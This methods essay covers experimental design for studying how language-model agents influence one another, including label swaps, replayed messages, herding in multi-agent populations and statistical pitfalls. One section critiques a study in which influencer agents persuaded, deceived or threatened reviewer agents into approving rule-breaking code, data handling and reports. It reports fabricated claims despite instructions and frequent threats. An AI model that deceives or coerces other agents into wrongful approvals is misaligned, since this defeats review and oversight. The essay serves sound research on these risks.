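### Recording and replaying the messages

A weak and a strong model each answer every question alone, and the experimenter saves their messages. The receiver also answers each question alone several times, to show how consistently it gives the same answer. On each trial, a fresh copy of the receiver sees the question, the receiver's first answer, one saved message and a request to answer again.

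Because the strong model will be right more often, the main test should use only questions on which both writers gave the same answer and the receiver gave a different one. The experimenter should report harmful and beneficial revisions separately. Questions on which the writers disagreed go into a second test, which measures the benefit of the strong model's greater accuracy. That benefit accounted for most of the improvement when Nilayam and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B a stronger peer.

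The receiver sees each recorded message with the label "the expert model", with the label "a small model", and with no label. The re-ask control and the no-source condition bring the total to eight conditions. All eight use the same request to answer again, and the experimenter rotates the option letters. Repeating the design with a second wording of the request would show whether the first wording contained a hint.

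Only the label should change between labelled conditions. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes a scale of source strength that runs from "One source suggests the answer might be X" to "According to the verified source, it is X". The second wording is both more authoritative and less hedged, so either difference could influence the receiver. Another comparison in the paper avoids this problem by introducing the same quoted sentence as coming from either an expert source or the user.

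The questions also have to leave room for an effect. Satla and Nagaraj showed models the same text and credited it to the model itself, to another assistant or to nobody. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised reliability ratings by about 0.10 points on a seven-point scale compared with the "other assistant" label. But the models corrected every wrong answer under both labels, so that test couldn't have shown a difference in correction rates. Researchers can run a pilot to find questions on which the receiver switches its answer only some of the time.

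### Reading the crossed table

Suppose the receiver switches to the answer in the message at these rates (the numbers are invented):

| Who wrote the message | "The expert model" | No label | "A small model" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| Weak model | 30% | 24% | 22% |

An experiment that used only truthful labels would measure a gap of 38 points, from 22 to 60. Replacing the weak model's message with the strong one's adds 30 points under any label, and changing the label from "a small model" to "the expert model" adds 8 points to either message. Compared with the middle column, the expert label raises the rate by 6 points and the small-model label lowers it by 2.

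Suppose also that 10 per cent of receivers switch to the same answer on a plain re-ask, and 18 per cent do so after reading the bare answer. The 60 per cent then builds up as follows:

60 = 10 (re-ask) + 8 (bare answer) + 6 (weak model's reasoning) + 30 (strong model's message) + 6 (expert label)

These are differences between averages, so they don't explain any individual switch.

Leaving out one combination of conditions can make it impossible to separate the causes of an effect. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026) measured an effect of 1.054 nats for source framing in Gemma 4, but each source header always came with its own body text. According to the paper, separating the header's effect from the body's would have required another condition, with an authoritative header above a neutral body.

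### When "the share due to capability" has no single value

A variant of the invented table differs in one cell, where the weak model's message persuades 50 per cent of receivers under the expert label instead of 30.

| Who wrote the message | "The expert model" | "A small model" |
|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 60% | 52% |
| Weak model | 50% | 22% |

Truthful labels still give a gap of 38 points, but the strong model's message now adds 30 points under the modest label and only 10 under the expert label. If we start from 22 and change the message before the label, the message accounts for 30 of the 38 points, or 79 per cent. If we change the label first, the message accounts for 10, or 26 per cent. Both calculations are correct. Averaging them gives 53 per cent, but that is just a convention for dividing the gap. A system builder needs the result in each cell, because the benefit of a better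 peer depends on the label it will carry.

A summary ratio has the same weakness. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested how seven vision-language models rate the credibility of news pages. It crossed the outlet's identity with the article's quality and divided the average effect of identity by the average effect of quality. In the original invented table, the equivalent ratio of label to message is 8 to 30, or 0.27. In the changed table it is 18 to 20, or 0.9, but the 18 is an average of the 8 points the label adds to the strong message and the 28 it adds to the weak one.

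Some real results look like the changed table. Das and Roy (2026), in *Collective Intelligence or Collective Error?*, gave open-weight agents from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Phi families evidence of varying quality from low- or high-status sources. They measured how often the agents moved towards the conclusion the evidence supported.

| Evidence | Low-status source | High-status source | Difference (points) |
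|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and correct | 80% | 87% | +7 |
| Weak and correct | 55% | 73% | +18 |
| Weak and incorrect | 16% | 42% | +26 |
| Strong and incorrect | 8% | 22% | +14 |

Status mattered least when the evidence was strong and correct, perhaps partly because agents who already accept 80 per cent of such evidence have little room to accept more. Comparing odds adjusts for this, and the interaction is still there. High status multiplied the odds of accepting the evidence by about 1.7, 2.2, 3.8 and 3.2, going down the table. But status increased acceptance of strong incorrect evidence less than acceptance of weak correct evidence when measured in percentage points, and more when measured in odds. An experimenter should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results. Das and Roy print no test of the interaction and don't name the exact models, so the pattern is only suggestive.

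### Separating the argument from its style

The 30-point gap between the strong and weak models' messages still combines the effect of argument with the effects of length, fluency and confidence. To separate them, the experimenter can have another model rewrite both messages in the same plain style and at the same length, keeping every step and the final answer. Suppose that, without labels, the strong model's rate falls from 54 to 48 per cent after the rewrite and the weak model's rises from 24 to 26. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 22, so style and length accounted for about 8 points.

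A rewrite can also change the argument by repairing a mistake in the weak message or dropping a step from the strong one, so somebody who hasn't seen the results should compare the steps in each original and its rewrite. Paraphrasing each message in its own style would help show whether rewriting alone changes the rate. The rewriting model should come from a different model family than the receiver, because wording from the same family may be unusually familiar to the receiver.

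The reverse test keeps the style and breaks the argument. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) contains pairs of messages, one with plausible statistics and one with specious ones. In one set, the only difference is a coefficient, which is 0.71 in the plausible version and 0.97 in the specious one. *Brand-as-Memory* matches its articles more loosely. Its well-sourced and dubious articles contain the same facts and differ in length by no more than 8 per cent. If a receiver follows the broken argument as often as the sound one, its choice doesn't depend on whether the argument is sound, perhaps because it can't detect the flaw.

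### Scripted peers against live ones

Soffer and colleagues script the peers' answers to put every receiver under the same pressure. With live peers the pressure would vary, because each peer's answer depends on its accuracy, on chance and on what it has read from other peers. Soffer and colleagues also point out that a receiver can't tell a live peer's answer from a scripted one with the same wording.

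The second argument is sound for a single message, which is why replaying works at all. But a live peer will seldom write exactly what an experimenter would script, and most exchanges have more than one message. Scripted peers leave out feedback, because a live peer can read the receiver's objection and answer it, concede or become more insistent. They also leave out selection, because live agents may choose which messages to pass on and whom to write to, as in the voting games of Del Giudice and colleagues. Small changes can also accumulate over many turns until the group is discussing something quite different from what it started with.

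These omissions matter less in Soffer and colleagues' own task because a single vote on a question with one right answer gave the peers nothing to negotiate. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) mentions another limit of written-in sources. When an experimenter decides at random whether a source is right, the receiver cannot learn which sources are reliable. A receiver that trusts an expert label at first might stop after the expert has made three mistakes.

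Replayed messages are a compromise, since a live model wrote them but can't reply. The experimenter can get closer to a real exchange by branching a live conversation, which means saving the transcript at some turn, copying it, changing only the label in one copy and letting both continue. The copies share the same history, so later differences must come from the label or from chance. Running each branch many times shows how large the chance differences are.

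### Running the same population many times

Live groups need a different kind of control because their agents affect one another. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) shows how to provide it. The paper adapts a 2006 experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs, with or without seeing how often others had downloaded each one. In the new version, agents looked at the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

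For each of 13 models, from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 populations, which they call worlds. In one independent world, 1,440 agents could not see other agents' choices. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, the agents saw how many recommendations every song had received so far, with the titles in random order. In another eight, the agents also saw these counts, but the most recommended songs were listed first. Every world started with all counts at zero.

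One measure compares each world with the independent one. If p is a song's share of recommendations in the influenced world and q is its share in the independent world, then, adding over all songs:

divergence = sum of p × ln(p ÷ q)

The other measure, unpredictability, is the average difference in a song's share between pairs of influenced worlds. Suppose there are only two songs, and agents working independently recommend them equally often. In one influenced world the first song gets 80 per cent of recommendations, and in another it gets 20. Each world has a divergence of 0.19, and the song's share differs between them by 60 points. Combining the two worlds would give each song 50 per cent, as if influence had no effect. An experimenter with only the first world might conclude that influence favours the first song, when its lead could have been an accident of the first few choices.

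Unpredictability was close to zero when Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the independent world into two halves of 720 agents. It was higher for all 13 models when agents could see the counts. A song's share of the first 30 agents' choices predicted its later popularity better than its independent appeal did, for 12 models when the titles were in random order and for all 13 when popular songs came first. A scripted experiment with fixed counts couldn't have shown this lasting effect of early choices, because no agent's choice would have changed what the next agent saw.

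The two kinds of influenced world also separate the effect of the counts from the effect of list order, though not perfectly. Comparing the random-order worlds with the independent one isolates the counts, but the sorted worlds add both a new order and a sentence telling agents about it. Hashemi and colleagues used the independent world to check whether models simply tend to pick titles near the top, and found that most chose about evenly from all positions.

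They also compared the models with the people in the 2006 experiment. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, later choices matched the songs' independent appeal better than earlier ones did. The models showed no consistent improvement of this kind. But the people listened to different songs and did a somewhat different task, so this comparison is much less controlled than the one between worlds.

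The agents in this study never exchanged messages, and each population contained only one model. An experimenter could apply the same plan to the opening case by running eight debate groups with truthful labels, eight with swapped labels and eight with none, alongside agents who answer alone. Experimenters can still control the conditions when agents talk to each other. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ran live teams on four models, including GPT-5.5, and varied message limits, team size and what members could see of one another's progress.

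### Counting questions, models and runs

A large number of answers can contain much less information than it appears to. Suppose the replay experiment uses 200 questions and five copies of the receiver, so that each condition produces 1,000 answers. If the copies' answers to the same question correlate at 0.6, the formula for the effective number of agents gives:

200 × 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 294

The 1,000 answers are worth about 294 independent ones. For a switching rate near 50 per cent, the margin of error is 5.7 points either way, rather than 3.1 points with 1,000 independent answers. More copies would hardly help, since even an unlimited number would be worth only 333 independent answers. Asking one copy 1,000 different questions would be far better.

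Resampling by item builds this into the analysis. A computer draws 200 questions at random, with replacement, from the original 200, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all the answers to each drawn question, from every copy and condition, and then recalculates the effects of message and label. After several thousand repetitions, the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results is the confidence interval. Das and Roy resampled by task this way. Satla and Nagaraj dealt with repeated answers by averaging them before comparing the labels.

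Measuring an interaction takes more data than measuring an average effect. In a table with two messages and two labels, the estimate of how much the label effect differs between messages has twice the margin of error of the average label effect, so estimating both with the same precision takes about four times as many questions. A study can therefore measure the average label effect well but have too few questions to determine whether the effect depends on the message.

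Resampling questions doesn't show whether a result holds for other models. Five receivers might all respond more to the expert label, but five unrelated models would agree in direction by chance one time in 16, and six would one time in 32. Models from the same family are related, so three sizes of Qwen are weaker evidence than three models from different companies. Soffer and colleagues tested their main differences across 12 models, which is better than treating every answer as separate evidence, but those models came from only three families.

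The writers pose the same problem. The 30-point message effect comes from comparing one weak writer with one strong writer, and the two also differ in training and style. To attribute the effect to capability, the experimenter would need several pairs of writers, preferably with capability gaps of different sizes. Repeating the same question with the same two writers would show only how stable the result is.

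### A study of persuasion, deception and coercion

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is a useful test for these controls because its setting is close to real use. In three of its five environments, one agent asks another to approve something that breaks the rules. The items to approve are proposals for handling personal data, programs with a security flaw or calculation error, and a scientific report that departs from its registered plan. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the influencer, the agent making the request. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 4.6 (also one of the influencers), GPT-5.4 mini or Gemma 4 31B.

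In the baseline, the influencer presents its request and accepts the decision. Instructing it instead to win approval by persuasion raised approval by 18.9 percentage points, compared with 31.2 for deception and 5.7 for coercion.

The study includes several controls needed for a causal claim. The reviewer's instructions stay the same throughout, every influencer is paired with every reviewer, and neither agent sees the other's instructions. The influencer has the same role and tools in the persuasion and deception conditions as in the baseline, so a more impressive title can't explain the higher approval rates in those two conditions.

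An influencer gives the reviewer more chances to approve. A baseline conversation ends with the reviewer's first decision, while an influencer can continue after a rejection until each side has sent four messages. Suppose a reviewer approves 5 per cent of requests each time it decides, whatever the influencer says. Four independent decisions would produce at least one approval in 18.5 per cent of conversations, 13.5 points more than a single decision, without any persuasion. Real decisions in one conversation won't be independent, so the true contribution is probably smaller. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include these extra opportunities. The experiment lacks a control in which an influencer resubmits the same request just as many times without adding an argument.

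The comparison between deception and persuasion doesn't need that control, since both conditions allow the same number of turns. The 12-point difference must come from the instructions and how the influencers acted on them. It may understate the advantage of lying, because 57 per cent of the persuasion transcripts contained a false claim even though the instructions prohibited fabrication.

A meeting-scheduling environment with two assistants gives a cleaner result. The persuasion and deception instructions both set the same goal and tell the influencer to hold out for its preferred time, but the deception instructions add that it need not limit itself to what is true. Influencers got their preferred time in 36.3 per cent of persuasion runs and 69.7 per cent of deception runs. Runs in both conditions ended by the same rule, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of permitting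 falsehoods. The baseline figure of 2.7 per cent is less comparable because those assistants were not told to hold out.

Coercion is harder to interpret. Influencers in that condition had extra tools for filing reports and raising complaints, and in two of the three review environments they also had a more senior role. Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made a threat in the reviews, yet it won approval as often (18 per cent) as Kimi K2.6, which made threats in 98 per cent of its transcripts. None of the approval messages cited a threat as a reason. The result therefore shows the combined effect of coercive instructions, extra tools and sometimes a more senior role, without showing that threats themselves work.

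Smith and colleagues also estimate the effects after excluding conversations in which the influencer refused or broke its instructions. For coercion, this raises the estimate from 5.7 to 15.0 points. Removing conversations because of what happened in them can undo the benefit of assigning the instructions in advance, since the remaining conversations may differ in other ways. The paper explains that the figures without exclusions are a safer basis for causal claims.

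Each combination of models had 100 runs per condition in each scenario, but the three review environments contain only six scenarios in total, and the scientific review has just one report. The confidence intervals show how reliably the effects recur in those six scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence that the effects would appear in new ones.

In the main finding, reviewers that let a determined influencer keep arguing after a rejection approved more requests that they should have rejected. A builder could reasonably end the conversation at the first decision as a precaution, whether those approvals came from good arguments, lies or repetition. The missing controls matter for a claim that stronger models are more persuasive. Testing that claim would require replaying different influencers' messages to the same reviewer at the same point in a conversation.

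### Which comparison tests which cause

| Possible cause of the switch | Comparison | Result if the cause is acting |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver was unstable | Plain re-ask against its earlier answers alone | It often changes its answer with no message |
| The peer had better reasoning | Strong and weak messages with the same answer, style and label | The strong argument moves more receivers |
| The peer was right more often | Questions on which the two writers disagree | The strong writer produces more beneficial revisions and fewer harmful ones |
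| Any asserted answer would do | Bare answer with no source against a plain re-ask | More receivers switch to the asserted answer |
| The label was persuasive | The same message under different labels | The rate changes with the label |
| The style was persuasive | Original messages against versions rewritten in one style | The strong message loses some of its lead |
| The request contained a hint | The whole design under two wordings of the request | The rates or the effects change with the wording |
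| Both models already leaned the same way | The receiver's answers when alone, and the same answer from a copy and from a different model | The receiver often gives that answer unprompted, and any extra pull from the copy disappears once the answers match |
| The exchange itself changed the outcome | Replicate live groups against agents working alone and receivers of replayed messages | Live groups diverge from one another and from both controls |
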